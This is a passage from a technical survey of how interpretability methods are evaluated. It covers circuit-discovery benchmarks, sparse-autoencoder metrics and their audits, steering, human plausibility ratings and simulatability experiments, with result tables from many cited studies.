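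| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Easy science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
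| Mask optimisation | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching and mask optimisation found the best circuits, and averaging gradients between the two inputs did best overall. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen, and it ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. This is surprising, since attribution patching only estimates what exact patching measures. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also patches one connection at a time, so if either of two connections can carry the signal, patching one has no effect (the two-bell problem).

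CMD gives small circuits very little weight. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the connections and everything with 5% would have a CMD of only about 0.03. A method that recovered nothing with half the connections would get 0.75, about the score of a random circuit. The benchmark therefore clearly separates good methods from bad ones, but two methods that score 0.01 and 0.03 could differ greatly on circuits small enough for a person to study.

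Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores from four methods, which raised CPR on the names task to 2.43 for GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for gradients averaged between inputs. Another team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. This, together with better rules for choosing among the remaining connections, raised CPR on the names task for Llama from 2.08 to 2.39. CMD hardly improved, and on the colour questions with Llama this team's CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for gradients averaged between inputs.

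Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. The two metrics are also computed on different circuits. For Gemma on the names task, averaging between inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. CPR is the average faithfulness of a set of circuits, and CMD is the average distance of their faithfulness from 1. A set with a CPR of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different sets.

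### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit can also change when the researcher collects slightly different examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

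They then resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times, searched for a circuit in each new dataset, and measured how much the circuits overlapped by intersection over union, the score also used to compare heatmaps with object outlines. The average overlap was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new examples instead. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This standard is strict for small circuits, because replacing one of seven connections lowers the overlap to 0.75.

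Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In one task, a small Llama model had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3. Yet the two circuits were about equally good, with answers that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs. The results on the names task are less informative, because every combination of settings gave a circuit whose answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs.

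Two different circuits can both be right if the model can compute the same answer in two ways. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since some of the instability may come from small samples and rough estimates. Either way, a researcher who publishes one circuit as "the" mechanism for a task is claiming too much unless other samples and settings produce much the same circuit.

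### Finding a variable

The other half of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests claims about what the model represents. Suppose a researcher thinks certain features of Llama's activations record whether to carry a one in addition. The tester copies those features from the run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into the run on 17 + 25, which needs one. If the researcher is right, the model now answers 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

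Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns directions in the activations from examples of the predicted answers. The other methods learn only which ready-made features to swap. These features can be raw neurons (here, individual numbers in an activation vector), principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or SAE features. The table gives the average score across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

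| Features | Position of the right answer, colours, Gemma | Position of the right answer, science, Llama | Continent of a city, Llama | Carried one, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Raw neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
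| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has an advantage because it builds its features for the variable in question. Comparing SAE features with raw neurons is fairer because both were selected the same way, and the SAE features did no better. This is a bad result for a method meant to find better units than neurons. However, an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas DAS needs a hypothesis first. This difference matters when people search a model for hidden faults.

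A low score can also mean the hypothesis is wrong. For Gemma, no method did better than chance at finding the carried one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry ones at all, or may represent the carried one in a way these methods cannot find.

In the competition, one team added a nonlinear step to the training of DAS, which raised the average score in Llama from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. The score for the carried one in arithmetic did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find variables that the model does not contain, because the method computes them itself. Higher scores from such a method are therefore not evidence of better explanations without further controls.

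### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder produces the features, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers used to compare SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuild the activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought together eight metrics to cover more of what users want:

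- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next word when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a short label predicts when a feature is active.
- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only one, two or five features.
- Feature absorption looks for unexplained gaps, as when a feature for words starting with S misses 5% of them because other features have taken them over.
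- RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact and leave related ones alone, for example by moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- Unlearning suppresses features related to biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that uses gender as a clue to profession, deletes the features most associated with gender, and measures how much the classifier improves.
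- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features most associated with one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

In automated interpretability, a widely used method, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label, such as "Arabic text". A language model then receives the label and new passages, some of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so it measures whether the label describes when the feature is active. It doesn't measure how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

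Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features from general to specific, were slightly worse than others at reconstructing activations, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But they came first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

Reconstruction scores can also be misleading when nearly all the variation in a model's activations lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found this in some models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The same direction disrupts rankings of the most important features, because each training run reconstructs it from a different set of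 features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run. In the models most affected, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

### Testing the SAE metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's metrics, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin is also a coauthor of the benchmark being criticized.

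Chanin began the audit by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be reliable when each is scored only once.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
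| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin could then calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered the true features, and build a perfect SAE for comparison. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs could be expected to learn. TPP's correlation with the match between learned and true directions was −0.03 when it deleted 10 features. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 deletions but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500 deletions. Even with 10 deletions, the perfect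 SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. Chanin could not test automated interpretability this way, because artificial activations come with no text to label.

The third part of the audit followed SAEs through training, which should improve them. With 500 deletions, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either metric. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five first places were on SCR and TPP.

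The remaining metrics could distinguish very different SAEs but often could not distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three training runs for each. Only 7 of 34 metrics (counting different settings separately) showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the variation between runs and checkpoints. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL's disentanglement score and two settings of sae-probes. For several of the other 27 metrics, the best-scoring variant was different in each of the three training runs.

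The metrics' rankings of four very different SAEs had an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, which is almost no agreement. This matters because most papers on SAEs propose a small change to an existing design. If researchers train each version once and report a single metric, which version scores best may well be due to chance.

### Random controls

An SAE with random parts gives a baseline for these scores, much as scrambled weights do for heatmaps. Chanin made two randomized versions of an SAE for Gemma. One had its decoder directions shuffled, so each feature activated on the same inputs as before but had another feature's direction. The other had random weights and about the same number of active features as the original.

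| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability did not detect the shuffled decoder, because both use only the encoder. They did detect the random weights, but the random SAE still scored 0.694, which makes 0.790 less impressive. SCR detected both damaged copies but ranks working SAEs badly, so detecting a broken SAE is not enough to validate a metric.

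Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic result with SAEs that were only partly random. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL.

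The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The experiment shows that an SAE can score well with much less freedom to learn than its designers assumed it needed. It doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Chanin's fully random SAE did much worse than the original.

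An experiment with known features supports this conclusion more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Steering

Steering tests what a feature does by holding it at a high value while the model writes, then checking whether the text shifts towards the concept in the feature's label. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared this with other ways of controlling a model and found that prompting worked best and that simple baselines also beat SAEs.

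Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had not given SAEs a fair test. They changed most of the benchmark but kept its scoring system, in which a language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

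| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Existing labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features | Tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums |
| Choice of features | Features already in the catalogue | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag |
| Strength of steering | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
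| SAEs | More features active at a time | About 10 features active at a time |

With these changes, SAE steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, did in AxBench. The number of active features made little difference. Random features with their catalogue labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the gain seems to come mainly from better labels and choice of features.

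Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher than SAEs, although the full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, and LoRA might have improved on them too. The two papers also answer different questions. A user who wants text about a particular concept needs a feature for that concept, as in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen instead show that when a feature matches its label well, steering it usually has the effect expected from its label. This supports using SAEs to explain models, even if it doesn't make them the best way to control one.

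Even a label that fits the text may describe only part of a feature's effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said it was only an AI. When they steered with the feature at a moderately high strength, the model dropped the disclaimer and wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these texts were fully coherent. Suppressing three related features together filled recipes and other instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases. To check whether the size of the disturbance to the activations could alone explain this damage, they also steered in random directions with the same overall disturbance, which produced it in 6 of 2,400 cases.

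Attribution methods can also be applied to SAE features, where agreement between methods is again weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ranked 116 features of GPT-2 by their importance for the sentiment of film reviews. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But the attributions had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the change when the researchers steered each feature, and they did not predict its direction. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the attributions explained a separate classifier trained on the SAE features, while the steering measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". A feature can help the classifier identify sentiment even if GPT-2 makes little use of it.

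## Plausibility: explanations that people rate as good

Most of the tests so far don't involve people, although people read the explanations. When researchers ask people, they usually ask whether an explanation seems right. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is faithful. Some papers call it coherence, localisation or comprehensibility, and *Unifying VXAI* groups these names together.

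Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a type of text classifier whose explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse. One part selects words from a film review, and a second part sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive. Suppose a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it selects "disappointed", and the second part returns "negative". "Disappointed" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful to the classifier as a whole, which would have called the review positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

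The opposite happens if the first part selects commas for positive reviews and full stops for negative ones, and the second part learns this code. The highlighted commas determine the second part's answer, but nobody would accept them as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes in three real classifiers of this kind by training another model to guess their decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. It usually did better than chance, reaching 69% for one classifier on film reviews, where chance was 50%. They say this shows only that nothing in the design prevents such a code, not that the classifiers use one.

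### How researchers measure it

Researchers most often use rating scales, on which people report how satisfied they are with an explanation, how clear it is or how much they trust the model. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, showed each of 166 people heatmaps from one of three methods (LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation). Satisfaction and trust did not differ between the groups, although Grad-CAM helped people most in judging how well the classifier performed. The researchers had planned for 174 people, so they could have missed a small difference. Each person also saw only one kind of map and so could not compare methods.

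In a forced choice, people compare explanations side by side and pick the one they prefer. This can reveal preferences that don't show up in separate ratings, but the preferred explanation may still be poor, and the result depends on which alternatives people see.

In the third approach, people mark the reasons themselves, and researchers score explanations by how well they overlap with these marks. For the HateXplain dataset, for example, annotators highlighted the words that justified their decision about a text. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, recall is the share of people's words that the explanation includes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For attributions, researchers can vary the cutoff for including a word and measure the area under the precision-recall curve.

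Suppose a review reads "The plot is not good and the acting is dreadful", and a person marks "not good" as the reason for calling it negative. An explanation that marks only "good" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. One that marks only "dreadful" scores 0 on all three, although it gives a better reason. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) warn in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* that overlap scores have this weakness in general. They add that for explanations written in words, copying the input can score higher than purpose-built methods. They also cite earlier work in which the reasons people marked did not necessarily do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the words a model needs for its prediction may differ from the ones people would choose.

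Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 used phrases in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those reported such a test, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases like "user evaluation" but not "user study" or "human study". Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five tested with users, but they argue that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. Many of the tests they found were also weak. Some asked people only whether an explanation was "explainable", and others compared a new method with one that was obviously worse.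 Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

### Can ratings test faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue, in their earlier paper on faithfulness, that ratings should play no part in testing it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who judge an explanation do not know the model's real reasons.
2. They therefore judge it by what they think the reasons should be.
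3. So their ratings measure plausibility, and researchers must not use them to test faithfulness.

They reject overlap with human-marked reasons on similar grounds. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and people's reasons for the right answer do little to explain why a model gave a wrong one.

Few people who use a large network already know what a correct explanation of its behavior would be. The exceptions are people who built the model to have a known answer, or who have experimented on it, for example by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii". They can check an explanation against what they know, so they don't need to rely on how convincing it seems. People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have understood the network correctly. Kim and colleagues showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked which of two concepts mattered more to a network, when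 the answer was approximately known. People chose correctly 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps may have caused the errors, but people were no less confident when they made them.

The second premise is only partly right, judging by a very large collection of ratings called PASTA. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, applied 20 explanation methods, 14 producing heatmaps and 6 using concepts, to classifiers' predictions on 1,000 images. They recruited 24 people in India and trained them for the task. Five people answered six questions about each of 21,100 explanations on a five-point scale, for a total of 633,000 ratings. (The paper gives each person's share as 147 explanations, but the total implies about 4,400.)

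Raters judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class and whether it could be trusted. The average answers were 2.83 and 2.82, which fits the premise that people trust explanations that agree with their own. Raters also gave explanations made of concepts slightly higher ratings when the wording was closer to reasons they had written themselves. Heatmap ratings, however, had no clear relation to the amount of attribution inside boxes that the raters had drawn around the important parts. They were clearly related to the total attribution and how spread out it was, so people seem to have responded partly to how a map looked.

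How plausible a saliency map looks to a rater is no better evidence about the network than the rater's own reasons are. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so a test based on it can penalise a faithful explanation of a strange mechanism. Ratings would track faithfulness if models always used the reasons people expect, but checking whether they do requires a different test. Explanations are also most useful when models use unexpected reasons, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

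Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to how well people perform a task when given explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect the model's reasons.

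In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg partly agree with the objection that even a faithful explanation fails if nobody accepts or understands it. They take the comma code to show that faithfulness is not enough, but they want people to understand an explanation, not necessarily to accept it. Someone who learns that the word "Iran" led the model to classify the review as negative should reject the decision. An explanation that persuades them to accept it by pointing to "disappointed" has misled them, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

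They instead want "aligned" faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is accurate and also works the way its readers assume it does. For highlighted words, they have the model decide from the whole text first and then highlight words that produce the same decision on their own. Readers can then safely take the words as evidence for the decision, but not as the main reason for it, because "disappointed" would pass this check if it was enough by itself to produce a negative prediction. The check is a form of the sufficiency test, so it also misses causes outside the highlighted words.

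So the reply is right about understanding but wrong about acceptance. Clarity ratings don't show whether people understand an explanation either, since the readers of the film review would probably have found "disappointed" perfectly clear.

### Ratings beside formal scores

If ratings and faithfulness metrics agreed in practice, researchers could use one in place of the other despite the argument above. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared them for the heatmaps in PASTA. Their faithfulness score combines sufficiency with a measure much like comprehensiveness. They computed it with several replacements for the removed pixels, including ROAD's fill, which blends in with neighbouring pixels. The table gives rank correlations between this score and the answers to three of the questions.

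| Metric | Matches my own explanation | Can be trusted | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROAD fill | −0.047 | −0.044 | 0.003 |
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | −0.036 | −0.037 | 0.005 |
| Maximum sensitivity, uniform noise | −0.326 | −0.323 | −0.193 |
| Sparseness | −0.134 | −0.131 | −0.075 |

With so many ratings, even a correlation of 0.077 is statistically significant, but it is far too weak to be useful. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that ratings and metrics measure complementary things. They are probably right, but the faithfulness metrics are unreliable, and a noisy metric would correlate weakly with ratings even if people could recognise a faithful map.

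The strongest correlations are with maximum sensitivity, where lower values mean more stable explanations. People did not have to judge stability in any of these three questions, so they may have preferred something else about the stable maps. The metric also wasn't adjusted for the size of the attribution values, so it may partly reflect which methods produce large numbers.

PASTA also shows what can happen when explanations are optimized for high ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings and used it to choose the best-rated explanation for each image. The chosen explanations had a faithfulness correlation of 0.063, close to the average of 0.058 for all explanations. They then modified RISE, which weights random masks by the model's score, by replacing some or all of that score with the predicted rating. When the predicted rating replaced the score entirely,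 the maps marked some areas without basis and left out others.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven metrics designed for counterfactual examples with people's ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* The models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks, and they classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by obesity level, and patients by whether they had heart disease. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, with about 24 people rating each one. The five ratings were so similar that Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality score.

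Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric had a significant correlation with this score, at 0.31. It was the trust score, which measures whether the altered example lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six had correlations below 0.1 in size. Results also varied between datasets:

- For mushrooms, four metrics, including the number and size of the changes, had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
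- For obesity, three metrics had positive correlations with several ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52. One of these was the share of the model's most important features that the counterfactual changed.
- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their scale runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so the signs of their results mean the opposite unless they reversed the scale before the analysis.

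They also tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the metrics, using five kinds of model. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average rating and negative for anything worse. Random forests did best, but their average R² was −0.47. The example they show in detail is satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. The best combination there reached 0.33, though the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by luck.

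The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5, or R² values of at least 0.40. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is sufficient, because a metric that could stand in for people's judgement would show a large effect. The results do make it unlikely that any of the seven metrics is a close substitute for ratings in general. But weaker relationships may exist, and some of the negative R² values probably come from fitting models to so few examples.

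People can easily read too much into ratings, as a study of heatmaps shows. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks. The first network had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and the third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the internal activations. Students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also compared three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The last two columns give results for CIFAR-10, one of the study's two image datasets.

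| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest | ROAD score (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 0.20 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 0.23 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 0.24 | 80.8% |

The ratings are good evidence that students found the smoothed network's maps easier to read. Many described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and said the smoothed network's maps matched the object better. The preferred maps were also sparser than the ordinary network's, whereas the raters in PASTA slightly preferred less sparse maps. The results probably differ because a sparser gradient map has less speckle, while a sparser heatmap may just mark a smaller area.

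The ratings are much weaker evidence of faithfulness. The three networks had similar ROAD scores on CIFAR-10, and their scores on the other dataset, pictures of clothing, were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. Each map also describes a different network, so the ordinary network's speckled map could still be accurate. Students put the least trust in the network that was right most often. The other two networks resist adversarial images much better, which could be a good reason to trust them, but the students could judge only from the maps.

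## Simulatability: predicting the model from its explanations

A simulatability test has people predict a model's outputs on new inputs, to measure what they have learned from an explanation instead of asking them to rate it. Someone who has learned that a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them should predict "husky" for a wolf in the snow. That prediction is correct if the network outputs "husky", even though the animal is a wolf.

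People can do badly on such a test because the explanation is unfaithful to the network or because it is too hard to use, and a low score doesn't show which. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between faithfulness and clarity. A full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything. A simple explanation is easy to apply but leads to wrong predictions if it is false.

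### The protocol and its controls

The test has two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for an altered copy of that input. A well-designed forward test runs as follows:

1. People study some inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations of those outputs.
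2. They predict the model's outputs on new inputs, without explanations.
3. The researchers compare their accuracy with the accuracy people reach after studying the same inputs and outputs without explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal let people see the explanation during the test, but an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME's usual display, for instance, includes the predicted probability. An "explanation" that consisted only of the predicted class would get a perfect score without teaching people anything about how the model works. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay in view because it explains the prediction for the original input, while people have to predict the output for an altered one.

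The comparison in the third step matters because people learn a lot from examples alone. An explanation may also make them pay more attention simply by giving them more to look at. Colin and colleagues therefore added a group that saw an uninformative explanation. It was a map, computed without the network, of the parts of each image that tend to attract attention.

As a remaining control, researchers choose inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person can predict 95% of its outputs by ignoring it and giving the true label. When the model is wrong on half the inputs, giving the true label scores only 50%, and so does always giving the opposite label in a task with two classes.

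### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine all of these controls except the uninformative explanation. They tested 32 trained undergraduates on two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. They compared five methods:

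- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output
- a series of small edits that ends by changing the output
- a model that compares each input with a typical training example, called a prototype
- a combination of the other four

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

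LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual tests. None of the other 18 comparisons was significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, and the two gains had margins of error of about 9 points either way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that large benefits are uncommon than that these two methods work.

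People can know what is enough to produce an output without knowing what would change it. In one of the failures, the model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that reviews like this one containing "bittersweet" get a positive output. The altered review had "teary" instead of "bittersweet" and two other changed words, and its output was negative. The rule didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet". Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

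The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The combined explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

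*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a different design to compare heatmaps with prototypes. In the main task, participants saw an image and an explanation for each of four possible classes, without the class names. They had to pick the correct class, and in the heatmap studies they also had to pick the class the network had chosen. Chance was 25%. There were 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total.

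On the second question, people often failed to identify BagNet's choice for photographs of birds, even though the explanations stayed in view and contained the answer, since BagNet always chooses the class with the most strongly activated heatmap. They identified its choice 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 69% and 54% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network.

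In a separate task, people saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct bird predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. The results for prototypes are harder to interpret because the researchers simplified those explanations so that people could follow them. Colin and colleagues consider this unfair to simpler methods, since a test should also measure complexity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises a different objection, that the simplified display hid the similarity values and so did not follow how these models classify an image.

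### Six attribution methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues also criticised the design used by Hase and Bansal, in which the same students always worked without explanations first and with them second. Some of the improvement could come from practice, since the students had seen the examples twice. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, each person worked under a single condition: one of six attribution methods, no explanation, or the uninformative map.

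The researchers recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. They excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or a check during the test, which left 723 people, about 30 for each condition in each task. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training images followed by seven test images. The training images stayed available during the test, so people did not have to memorise them.

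- In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People had to discover this bias.
- In the second, a network distinguished the leaves of two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. People had to learn its strategy, which seems to depend on the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- In the third, a standard ImageNet network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confuses. People had to understand its mistakes.

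The score is a ratio. After K training images,

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

where accuracy is the share of test images on which people correctly predicted the network's output. Colin and colleagues summarise the three rounds by the area under the curve of utility against K. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. On huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% over the three rounds and people without explanations averaged 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.34.

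In the table, an asterisk marks a score significantly better than with no explanation. The first attribution row is for the method the paper calls Saliency, which uses the size of the gradient.

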